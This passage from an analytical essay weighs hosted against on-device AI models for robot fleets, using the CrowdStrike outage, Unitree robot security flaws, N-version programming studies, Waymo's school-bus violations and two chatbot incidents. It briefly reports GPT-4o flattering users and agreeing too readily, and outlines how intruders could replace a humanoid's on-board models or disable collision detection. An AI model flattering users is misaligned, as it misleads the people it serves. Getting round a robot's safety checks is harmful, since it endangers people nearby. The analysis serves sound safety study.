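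The case is good evidence that a server mistake can give one outsider access to a whole fleet, even if the outsider isn't an expert hacker. Galaxus stresses that nobody had to hack the servers. The case is weaker evidence about hosted AI models, because the fault was in the servers' permissions, not in a model's decisions. A vacuum with an on-device model and a cloud camera could have had the same vulnerability. However, a robot that depends on a hosted model can't simply do without the connection.

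DJI found no sign that anyone had misused customers' data and attributed the activity mostly to researchers' tests. If a stalker had found the hole first, closing it would not have erased any recordings he had made. In a robot strong enough to lift a person, the same permissions mistake could have led to injuries.

### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

The clearest example of a faulty release comes from the American security company CrowdStrike, whose Falcon program watches business computers for signs of attack. CrowdStrike releases new versions of Falcon and also sends out small files of detection rules from the cloud, so that the program can recognise new attacks without a new version. At the time, customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind, but this did not delay the rule files.

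CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a mismatch had been present since February 2024. A new type of rule had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The early rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value, and the tests didn't reveal the problem. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value in that field. Falcon tried to read a 21st value, past the end of its list, and crashed. Because Falcon runs partly in the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too.

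CrowdStrike had a program to check such files before release, but the checker assumed that all 21 values would be present. Four earlier releases of these rules had worked, which gave the staff more confidence in the fifth. A fault in a robot model could likewise cause no problems through several updates and appear only when a new instruction makes the robot use an ability that nobody has tested properly.

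CrowdStrike released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC and reversed it at 05:27, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). In those 78 minutes the update disabled about 8.5 million Windows devices, Microsoft estimates in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but the disruption was widespread because many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services.

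Reversing the change protected computers that had not yet received the file, but many that had received it crashed each time they started, before they could download the good version. CrowdStrike advised restarting them on a wired network, which connects faster than Wi-Fi. If that failed, somebody had to start the computer in a restricted mode and delete the file. TechTarget reported that several security companies noted people would have to do this separately on each machine.

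Disk encryption made the repairs harder. The outage itself kept some organisations from reaching the recovery keys they needed to get into their computers, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*. Microsoft released a tool, described in its *KB5042429*, that automated much of the repair, but staff had to start the affected devices from separate boot media, such as a USB stick, to use it. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. By 29 July, ten days after the faulty update, about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows computers were back online. This was close to a full recovery, since the number normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week.

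CrowdStrike described the faulty file as "configuration data", not code, which makes it the closest parallel in the case to a changed prompt or server setting. The company put each new version of its program through Microsoft's certification tests, along with the rule files that existed then, but the faulty file came almost five months after the version that introduced the mismatch. A hospital that approves a hosted robot after careful tests could be in the same position if the host rewrites the model's instructions the following month. CrowdStrike has since changed how it releases these files.

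### What a rollback can undo

The CrowdStrike failure is an imperfect analogy for hosted robots, and the main difference favours hosting. Falcon runs on the customer's computer, and the bad file stopped that computer from fetching the corrected one. A bad hosted model stays on the server, so the company can restore the earlier version there without sending technicians to fix each robot. Robots that run their AI on-device and get updates from the vendor are more like the computers of CrowdStrike's customers, because a bad update could stop them from starting or connecting.

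Some robots might still need a visit from a technician. A humanoid that has fallen down the stairs or a robot arm that has jammed against a shelf won't recover just because its next commands are better. The company may also need working servers to restore the old model, and a fault or an intruder may have locked its engineers out. Despite these serious problems, most of the fleet would probably avoid the machine-by-machine repair that took CrowdStrike's customers so long.

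Hosting compares less well in the minutes before the rollback. Computers that were offline between 04:09 and 05:27 never received the bad file. An on-device robot that downloads updates at night could likewise avoid a bad version that the company released and withdrew in the morning, even if the robot was cooking at the time. Hosted robots can't avoid it while they are working, because a change the company makes for all of them takes effect immediately, whether the version it replaces was flawed or safe.

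The CrowdStrike fault was also easy to notice, because millions of computers showed blue error screens. If a new version of a robot model is slightly worse at judging where a person's fingers are, it will still answer requests, and the servers will appear to be working normally. Even with recordings from the whole fleet, the company may need several injury reports before it suspects the new version.

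Restoring an earlier version of the software doesn't heal people the faulty version has already injured, and some may never fully recover. Suppose 10,000 robots each do six tasks an hour, and a bad version injures somebody once in every 10,000 tasks. If the company restores the old version after 78 minutes, the robots will have done 78,000 tasks and injured about eight people. If the fault is less obvious and the company takes 48 hours to act, the number rises to about 288, even though the rollback itself takes the same few minutes.

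The figures are invented, and CrowdStrike's failure can't provide a real injury rate because the published counts are of computers. But the figures do show that a quick rollback limits how many people a bad version can hurt, and that the limit depends on how soon somebody notices the harm. If a fault can kill or maim the first time it appears, the company has to catch it before the whole fleet starts using the new version.

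## The case for on-device models, and how independently they fail

Robots with on-device models don't all have to switch to a new version at once. Each keeps its copy until somebody replaces it, so a bad release can hurt people only through the robots that have installed it. Defenders of on-device models can add that these robots don't need a server to keep working.

### What the owner gains

In *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*, Google's Parada (2025) explains that an on-device model suits tasks that are sensitive to delay and places where the connection is unreliable or absent. For example, a robot with its own model can finish lifting a patient even if the maker's servers fail partway through.

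Outsiders also have a harder time changing the model during use, because the robot computes its next movement on board instead of receiving it from a server. If only the owner can install new versions, a hospital can test one with its own beds and hoists and expect the robots to run the same version next month. CrowdStrike's customers had no assurance that its rule files would stay the same.

Owners can also choose when to update. A factory can wait for a planned shutdown, with an engineer present, and a family can wait a month to see whether the update makes other people's robots drop things. Because owners update at different times, the robots run a mixture of versions, and a bad version that the maker withdraws within days never reaches the slower owners.

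But an owner who delays updates to avoid a bad version also gets good versions late, and nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. An on-device model also has to fit on a small computer, which may make it less capable. In Parada's charts, Google's flagship robot model does better than the on-device one at handling new situations and following instructions, though sometimes only slightly. Google DeepMind still lists tasks unlike those in the training data as a weakness of the 2026 version. A kitchen robot that copes badly with unfamiliar objects may hurt people more often, even if it never loses its connection.

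### Four things that robots can share

Two robots fail independently if the failure of one doesn't change the probability that the other will fail. Robots running on-device models can fail together because they have the same flaw, meet the same trigger, are open to the same attacker, or update on the same day.

Copies of a model share its flaws, so if one mistakes a glass hob for a worktop, the others will too. Running different versions helps less than it seems to, because a new version usually keeps much of the old one. Waymo's flood recall, for example, covered two generations of its driving system. Different products may also share a flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity agency's list of known security holes, covers two robot dogs and two humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree. All four had the same hole because Unitree had built their firmware,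 the software that runs them, from the same code.

Triggers vary more. If the robot misjudges the hob only when low sunlight reflects off the glass, the accidents will happen in different kitchens on different days. But if a supermarket sells thousands of a new kind of pan in one week and the robots can't grip it, many robots will fail at almost the same time. Hosted robots also work in different kitchens, so varied triggers are no reason to prefer on-device models.

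On-device models could help more against an attacker, who may have to reach the robots one by one. This protection disappears if the robots share a key. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found the same built-in encryption keys in every unit of Unitree's G1 humanoid. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Shark's robot vacuums had separate digital certificates, but the permissions were so broad that a certificate from one vacuum could command others in the same cloud region. It also describes a new public database of security flaws, in which 167 of 255 robot-specific entries could be exploited over a network without a login or any action by the user. These are flaws that researchers have found and published, so the figure doesn't show what share of robots is vulnerable.

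Keeping the model on the robot also doesn't guarantee that updates are genuine. *CVE-2026-1442*, a record in the American government's National Vulnerability Database, describes weak protection for firmware updates on Unitree robots, including the Go2 robot dog. An unauthorised person could alter an update and the robot would still accept it as genuine.

Update dates can differ widely if owners install new versions themselves, but robots updated by the vendor may all download a new version on the same night, which makes them more like hosted robots. A thousand identical robots could also have different triggers, passwords and update days and still all have the flaw they started with.

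### A thousand robots with one model or two

Suppose 1,000 kitchen robots carry identical copies of a model, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has a dangerous flaw the tests missed. There is then a 10 per cent chance that all 1,000 robots have the flaw and a 90 per cent chance that none do. By contrast, if each robot had an independent 10 per cent chance of a worn motor, about 100 robots would have one, and the chance that all 1,000 did would be practically zero.

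Now suppose 500 of the robots use a different company's model, which also has a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous flaw. If the two companies' mistakes are independent, the chance that both models are flawed is 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. That chance is higher if the companies tend to make the same mistakes. The last row of the table shows the case where, if one model is flawed, the other has a 50 per cent chance of being flawed too.

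| Arrangement | No robots flawed | 500 flawed | All 1,000 flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Two models, independent mistakes | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Two models, related mistakes | 85% | 10% | 5% |

The average number of flawed robots is 100 in every row, so a second model doesn't make the typical owner safer. It raises the chance that at least one robot has a flaw but lowers the chance that they all do, which matters if a city's ambulances could cope with half the accidents but not all of them. A second model makes a flaw in every robot ten times less likely if the two models fail independently, but only half as likely if their mistakes are related. If the second company is less careful and its model has a 20 per cent chance of a flaw, the average rises to 150.

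The other kinds of independence change how many people get hurt and when. If 1,000 flawed robots each meet the trigger separately, on one day in 1,000, they will cause about one accident a day, but a trigger that reaches every kitchen at once could cause 1,000 accidents in a day. If the flaw is a security hole, an attacker who has to visit each house may reach only a few robots, while one with a shared key may reach them all. Different update dates can help or harm. If 300 of the 1,000 owners have installed a new version, 300 robots are dangerous when that version introduces the flaw, and 700 are when it removes the flaw.

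A host could get the same protection against a flaw in either model by splitting its customers between the two, though an intruder or an outage might still affect both groups.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

It is hard to know in advance how closely two robot models' mistakes would be related, but software engineers have tested this with ordinary programs. In the 1970s they proposed "N-version programming", in which separate people write several programs from the same specification, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, two will almost never be wrong together.

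In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students write 27 programs for a simple missile-defence problem, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran all 27 on a million further cases and checked the answers against a thoroughly tested reference program.

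The programs were very reliable individually. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

Some students had made the same mistake. One task was to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which a program can do by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot to check for 180. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. About half of the faults they found occurred in two or more programs.

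Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students criticised the experiment for its small programs, its 200-case acceptance test and what Avizienis called a "casual programming process". They thought a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed out that in a UCLA study of six flight-control programs, only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

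In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because programs with different faults can still fail on the same case. They found no evidence that the UCLA study tested whether failures were independent. The study's 64-page specification also dictated many of the methods, which left the programmers less room to differ.

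*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* provides the best answer to the critics. It reports on a NASA study, led by David Eckhardt, of 20 programs written at four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, the study also found that the programs did not fail independently, although the programmers used a method close to UCLA's and one of the critics, John Kelly, was on the team. All these experiments used students, so professional teams might have fewer failures in common.

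Using separate programs still made failure much less likely. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program failed in 0.07 per cent of cases on average, while a majority of three failed in 0.004 per cent. If the failures had been independent, the second figure would have been about 0.0001 per cent. A robot company could wrongly conclude that a joint failure was almost impossible if it multiplied two models' failure rates.

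It would also be hard to test how independently the models fail. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when they have to be extremely rare. Aviation engineers, for instance, aim for no more than one failure of a critical system in a billion hours. A company with 10,000 robots working day and night would need more than 11 years to collect a billion hours of operation.

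Robot models may share more mistakes than the students' programs did, because companies can start from the same open model or train on the same public recordings. Google DeepMind built its 2026 on-device model from its Gemini Robotics 1.5 technology and its Gemma models, so a fleet that combined it with another Google robot model might have little variety. Developers can adapt the on-device model with as few as 50 to 100 demonstrations of a task, according to Parada, and this would make their copies differ. But 100 demonstrations of folding shirts are unlikely to remove a general flaw in how the model recognizes glass.

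According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), AI has also made it cheaper to produce many versions of ordinary programs, and people have started experimenting with this again. If one language model writes all the versions, they may well share more faults than programs written by students 3,000 miles apart.

### Unitree fixed its cloud before its robots

In 2026 Unitree had to fix one security hole in its cloud service and others in its robots, so the two kinds of repair can be compared. On 27 August the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two ways to take full control of the G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's humanoid weighing about 90 pounds (41 kilograms). He had reproduced the flaws on four robots, according to *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), a report in the Russian computer-security magazine Хакер.

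One attack started over Bluetooth and relied partly on a mistake in Unitree's cloud service, which didn't check ownership and would give any customer the secret key to somebody else's robot. Unitree added the check between 1 July and 6 August, according to Laflamme's timeline, quoted in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026). After that, an attacker needed either a key obtained earlier or an account linked to the target robot. The check protected every G1 EDU, including those with old firmware.

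The flaws in the robots themselves took longer to resolve. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected. The Hacker News could not verify that any released version fixed the flaws when it published *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) on 28 August. Five days later, Хакер reported that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems, but that it was unclear whether owners could get them.

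The situation looked better by 4 December. According to Laflamme, Unitree had released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, and Modern Robotics & A.I. wrote that it reportedly blocks the Bluetooth attack. Laflamme had not checked the fix himself. It is unclear how many owners have installed it, and robots without it still have the old flaws.

The case supports the argument that a company can fix its own servers faster than it can fix its customers' robots. But the cloud service had helped create the danger by handing out the keys. The flaws were security holes in software around the AI, so the case can't show how long a company would take to correct bad behaviour in an on-device model.

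Laflamme warned that an intruder could replace the G1's on-board AI models or turn off its collision detection, which weakens the claim that outsiders can't change an on-device model. Keeping the model on the robot protects it from an intruder on the host's servers, but not from one who has taken over the robot.

Laflamme also showed that a compromised G1 could attack another one nearby. If such attacks worked widely, they could spread through a warehouse of robots without passing through the maker's servers each time. But The Hacker News reported that he tested this on only two robots in one room, and that the cloud fix stops that exact demonstration. His version therefore depended on a central service.

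Makris and Finisterre said an earlier Unitree flaw could spread between robots in Bluetooth range, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems and would release an update soon, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025). Robot-to-robot spread is a credible danger where many identical machines work close together, but between houses out of Bluetooth range, an attack would need another way to spread.

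### The safety layers that developers have to add

A company that hosts a robot model can put its own filters around it. With an on-device model, the robot's builder may have to do more of this work. Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) recommended that developers add an "embodied reasoning" model, which can recognise that an action is dangerous because of what the objects are or who is nearby. It also recommended controllers designed for the specific robot, to avoid collisions and limit force. Parada's announcement advised developers to test the complete system and to have people deliberately try to make it do something unsafe.

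The July 2026 card repeats this advice and adds balance control and hardware-specific safety mechanisms to the list. Google DeepMind reports that it ran its own safety tests on particular robots, measuring collision rates, movement quality and how well the model coped with unfamiliar conditions, but the card gives no results. The tests mainly involved standing robots with two arms. The card does not cover the risks of mobile robots or whole-body control, so a developer who installs the model on a walking humanoid would have to find out for itself whether the robot might fall on someone.

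Dividing the work among many developers could make their robots fail more independently, since a mistake in one company's force controller won't necessarily appear in another's. But some developers will have less money and experience than Google, and an owner can't easily tell whose safety layer is weak.

Google's advice also brings back some dependence on a network, because its current embodied reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is hosted. If a developer uses it to check an on-device model, the robot can move a pan of hot oil without a connection, but checking whether the pan is in a dangerous place requires one. The developer could put a smaller reasoning model on the robot, if its computer has room. Otherwise, the developer has to decide in advance which tasks the robot may continue when the connection drops. It could probably keep folding shirts, but it shouldn't keep frying.

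## How quickly flaws are found and fixed in practice

A company that hosts its robots' model can replace it across the whole fleet in minutes, but only after someone has noticed the flaw and made a better model. *Exposure time* runs from the flawed model's first use in service until every robot is free of the flaw, and delivering the fix is only one of its five parts.

If a kitchen robot keeps leaving pans hanging over the edge of the counter, somebody has to notice the pattern. Engineers have to find the cause, which might be a camera, the planner or a recent update. The company has to decide that the problem is serious enough to act on. Engineers then have to make a fix that works, and the company has to deliver it to every robot. These steps can overlap, and the company can roll back the software or restrict what the robots do before it knows the cause.

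Central hosting shortens the time it takes to deliver a fix. It may also help the company notice flaws sooner, because the company already receives the robots' camera images. The three steps between noticing a flaw and delivering the fix depend on the engineers, the managers and how hard the flaw is to understand, and central hosting doesn't guarantee any of them.

### Waymo's cars and the school buses

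Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. Regulators' documents date most of the steps from the faulty release to the repair. The cars are vendor-updated rather than centrally hosted, so the case can't show how fast a host would deliver a fix. A host would still have to go through the other four parts, though.

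NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed by Waymo, traces the flaw to a software release of 20 August 2025, which the company deployed widely in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that made them move if they were holding up a bus or another priority vehicle. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, so the car drove on.

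The first event that Waymo later linked to the flaw happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then continued before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Waymo's monitoring detected this. News media reported that on the same day, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped at a school bus and then drove around the front of it, near students who were getting off. That news report led NHTSA to open an inquiry on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA thought earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

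During October, Waymo's engineers investigated why its cars were passing more school buses, found the behaviour responsible and wrote a software change. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release the change outside the normal schedule. Waymo then tested it and delivered it in stages.

| Stage | Dates in 2025 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Release to first known event | 20 August to 22 September | 33 |
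| Recognising the pattern, finding the cause, writing a fix and deciding to release it | 22 September to 30 October | 38 |
| Testing the fix | 30 October to 5 November | 6 |
| Delivering it to every car | 5 to 17 November | 12 |

Delivery took 12 of the 89 days. If Waymo could have switched every car to the new software on 5 November, the average car would have had it about six days sooner, assuming a steady rollout. Most of the cars had been running the flawed version for about seven weeks by then, so instant delivery would have cut their exposure by roughly a tenth. Waymo also chose to deliver the fix gradually, and a careful central host might do so too.

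A rollback might have been quicker, since the behaviour had appeared only with the August release, but Waymo's filing doesn't mention one.

People outside Waymo noticed many of its cars' school bus violations. Cameras on Austin's school buses record vehicles that pass illegally, and the registered owner receives the violation by mail. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. Household robots have no equivalent of the bus camera. A host would have to rely on its own recordings and owners' complaints, and a family may not report a near miss, such as a pan that almost fell.

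### The violations that followed the fix

Waymo wrote to the Austin Independent School District on 5 November that software updates were in place. Five more school bus violations followed. In one, a car passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district's lawyers concluded in the letter *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

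The letter may have been wrong about which part of the process failed. Waymo had only begun delivering the fix on 5 November, and all 19 violations in the district's count happened at least three days before delivery finished. Some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. If so, this is the best evidence in the case for central hosting, because switching every car to the new software instantly might have prevented those violations.

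On 1 December, a Waymo passed a stopped school bus two weeks after the last car received the update, so slow delivery can't explain the violation. The bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, the district's police chief said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving*. The citation was the district's 20th of the school year.

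The next day, Waymo's safety board decided on a recall, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. The recall did not change the cars further, since they had all received the remedy by 17 November.

Waymo also tested two cars in Austin for four hours with seven school buses of different makes. A school official said in an article held by the Oregon Legislature that "two or three" violations followed the test. One happened on 19 December, when an adult and a child were crossing the street (The Independent, *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*). The school district had issued 25 tickets by March 2026, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

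At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from the federal accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The November update changed the software so that cars would not prioritize moving out of a bus's way over staying still, so it couldn't prevent the assistant's mistake.

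Earlier signs had suggested more than one cause. Atlanta's schools had reported six cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), although the software release that Waymo blamed dates from August. Waymo's filing links only 12 citations to the flaw, fewer than Austin alone had recorded by mid-November. A company can fix a real flaw in every car and still leave people exposed to similar behaviour.

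On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's update had worked. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo completed the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

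The update probably helped, and the regulator's finding doesn't prove otherwise. The flawed release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while the regulator had almost a year of driving to examine afterward. In Austin, the school district counted about 1.5 violations a week before the update and issued six more tickets in roughly the next 16 weeks, or about 0.4 a week. School holidays explain part of the drop. Waymo's cars still put children at bus stops at risk for months after the company delivered the fix.

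### Being able to stop a fleet and choosing to

In a letter of 20 November, the school district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. The district didn't want to wait for engineers to find every cause. Waymo had the technical means to impose such a restriction, and it later restricted its whole fleet on the same day that one of its cars drove into a flood.

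Waymo refused. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune that company officials had initially rejected the district's view that the cars threatened students. When Reuters asked Waymo about the refusal, the company did not explain it but said it had "swiftly implemented software updates" and would continue to improve, according to a copy of the Reuters report in the AI Incident Database.

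Waymo publicly defended its cars as safer than human drivers. It said that the November updates made them better than humans around school buses in particular, and that they have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. Waymo also stated in its recall filing that the flaw caused no collisions. Human drivers do often pass school buses illegally, with a little over 7,000 illegal passes in the Austin district, according to School Transportation News.

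If Waymo is right, a halt could have done harm. It would have taken the cars off the road for more than eight hours a day, and some passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead. Those drivers might have injured more people than the halt protected. Waymo also had some excuse, because the district's letter arrived three days after the last car had received the update, and the company could reasonably have expected the violations to end.

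But the pedestrian figure covers all kinds of driving, while the district was worried about children stepping out around a stopped bus. A fair comparison would count how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each meet a stopped bus, and how often they pass it. On 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo how often its cars had encountered stopped buses (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). After the violation of 1 December, Waymo also had less reason to assume that the update had solved the problem, and a halt of a week or two would have given it time to find out.

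Pickford said human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning." A ticket for one Waymo doesn't affect how the others drive until the company changes their shared software.

The district could ask for a halt and issue tickets, but Texas has barred cities from regulating autonomous vehicles since 2017. Tanya Topka, the head of the federal regulator's defects office, emailed Waymo on 24 November to ask whether it had stopped the cars at the requested hours or planned to (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). In an information request on 3 December, the regulator asked how Waymo decides when to ground its fleet or restrict where it operates, but it did not order a halt in either message.

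Cost may explain why Waymo acted so differently after the flood. Avoiding certain roads in bad weather loses some trips, whereas the district's request would have removed the cars from Austin during both rush hours. A company with hosted robots would face the same kind of decision. It could switch off every robot within minutes, but it would lose money and anger customers while they were off, and it might believe that the robots were safer than the people who would replace them.

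### Two hosted language models

Chatbots are a better test of how fast a host can act, because their models run on company servers. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that by Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the written instructions that accompany each conversation. On Monday it started a rollback that took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI did not publish the percentage of users affected, but the update replaced the default model, so it reached practically everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The company had about 500 million weekly users at the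 time.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model seemed slightly off. The company released it anyway, because the other tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Once OpenAI changed its mind, it could roll the model back quickly because it hosted the model, without needing a full explanation of what had gone wrong.

Anthropic had much more trouble finding the cause of its faults. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate errors in the systems that run its Claude models, which made some answers worse in August and early September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8 per cent of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model started going to servers configured for a different kind of request. A routine change on 29 August sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August,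 the error affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

Two other errors appeared in late August, and the three together produced a confusing mix of complaints. Anthropic's regular tests didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. Anthropic began deploying a fix for the first error on 4 September and finished on its own platforms on 16 September, six weeks after the error began.

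The fix took 12 days to deliver, the same as Waymo's update. Hosting makes instant delivery possible, but a company with many servers may still update them gradually. The errors were also in the serving systems, so a robot running its own copy of a model could not have had its requests sent to the wrong server.

The two cases suggest that a host can act quickly when a fault affects everyone and follows a single recent change. If an updated model makes robots drop every third glass, the maker will probably suspect the update within a day. But it could spend weeks looking for the cause if one group of servers occasionally makes robots misjudge a distance while most robots work normally. The timelines in both cases come from the companies involved, and the failures were bad answers, which people can ignore more easily than a robot arm's wrong movements.

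### How many machines receive the fix

Waymo's update reached all 3,067 affected vehicles, which is about the best result remote delivery can achieve. The maker of a household robot has less control over the machines it has sold, and there are few public figures on how many of them receive updates. For instance, it is unclear how many owners have installed the firmware that Unitree released for its humanoid in September 2026.

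In *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa and colleagues (2015) studied 1,593 security flaws in ten popular programs, using five years of data from 8.4 million ordinary computers. The median share of computers that had the fix by the time a method of attack became available was at most 14 per cent. Programs that updated themselves automatically were fixed significantly sooner, which supports vendor-updated robots over owner-updated ones.

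*The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), by Durumeric and colleagues, tracked the repair of a flaw in the encryption software of web servers. The flaw was heavily publicised, but administrators had to install the fix themselves. Two days after the announcement, 11 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable. Repairs levelled off after about two weeks, and almost two months after the announcement 3 per cent were still vulnerable. Families with a robot may well be slower to install fixes than professional administrators.

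Suppose 3 per cent of a fleet of 10,000 robots never receive a fix. Over the next year, those 300 robots will run with the flaw for 109,500 robot-days, about as many as the whole fleet accumulates in 11 days. For an ordinary accident risk, leaving those robots unfixed is therefore about as bad as taking 11 days longer to find the cause. For a security hole it may be much worse, because attackers seek out unfixed machines. With a hosted model, no robots are left unfixed, provided the flaw is in the model or the servers.

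### New weights between one task and the next

The gap in update speed between hosted and vendor-updated models is already small in the laboratory. *SOP* describes a system that trained ten two-armed robots to restock groceries, fold laundry and assemble boxes. The robots fetched new weights within seconds to tens of seconds. Each download was only about 780 megabytes because the language part of the model stayed unchanged and the system sent only the updated weights. A home connection of 100 megabits a second could fetch that in about a minute.

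A hosted robot can switch models in the middle of a task, while a robot in the SOP system first finishes its current attempt, which the researchers limited to 500 seconds for folding a T-shirt. Hosting therefore gets a fix to an online robot only minutes sooner. Waymo took 77 days after the faulty release to have a fix ready to deliver.

SOP can also make some fixes faster. When a robot is about to fail, a person takes over and shows it what to do, and the system trains on the correction. In grocery restocking tests, one robot took 174 minutes to reach an 80 per cent success rate, while four robots sharing their experience took 72. Robots folding laundry often missed their grip on the cloth, and training reduced these misses without an engineer having to find the cause.

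The method works best on frequent failures that a person can see coming. If a robot does something dangerous once in 10,000 days, people will have almost no chances to correct it. The researchers measured completed tasks and speed, not injuries, so their results can't show that a new version is safer around people.

A commercial product would need more checking than the SOP experiment did. SOP's training program publishes new weights every 25 training steps, which leaves no time to test whether a robot that has become better at folding shirts has become worse at noticing a hand. Waymo updated its first cars six days after its decision. If a robot company spends six days testing each new version, customers will hardly notice whether delivery then takes a second or a minute, though a robot that is switched off when the update arrives may wait longer for it.

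## Comparing frequent small harms with one rare large one

Hosting a model centrally gets each fix to the robots sooner, which should prevent some injuries every year. But it also means that one mistake or one intruder could injure hundreds of people in an afternoon. Estimating how often each kind of harm happens and how many people it hurts gives a rough first answer about which matters more.

### A model with eight inputs

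This example compares two fleets that use the same AI model in the same kinds of homes. In the first, owners install updates themselves and there is no central channel, so each fix takes time to spread. The second is hosted, and every robot gets each fix as soon as it is ready. The values below are invented and assume the robots work 24 hours a day.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
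| f | Flaws that need a fix, per year | 4 |
| N | Robots in the fleet | 10,000 |
| h | Injuries per robot-hour from one flaw | 0.000001 |
| L | Average delay in delivering a fix, in hours | 720 (30 days) |
| g | Fleet-wide events per year | 0.02 (one in 50 years) |
| p | Share of the robots that an event reaches | 1 |
| H | Injuries per robot-hour during an event | 0.01 |
| D | Length of an event, in hours | 2 |

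Once a fix is ready, the flaw stays in the owner-updated robots for another L hours on average. Hosting removes that delay, and the number of injuries it prevents each year is:

f × N × h × L = 4 × 10,000 × 0.000001 × 720 = 28.8

The number of injuries that the central channel adds in an average year is:

g × p × N × H × D = 0.02 × 1 × 10,000 × 0.01 × 2 = 4

Hosting therefore prevents about 25 more injuries a year than it causes. The four injuries a year from the central channel are an average. In a typical run of 50 years, the channel would cause 200 injuries in one year and none in the other 49.

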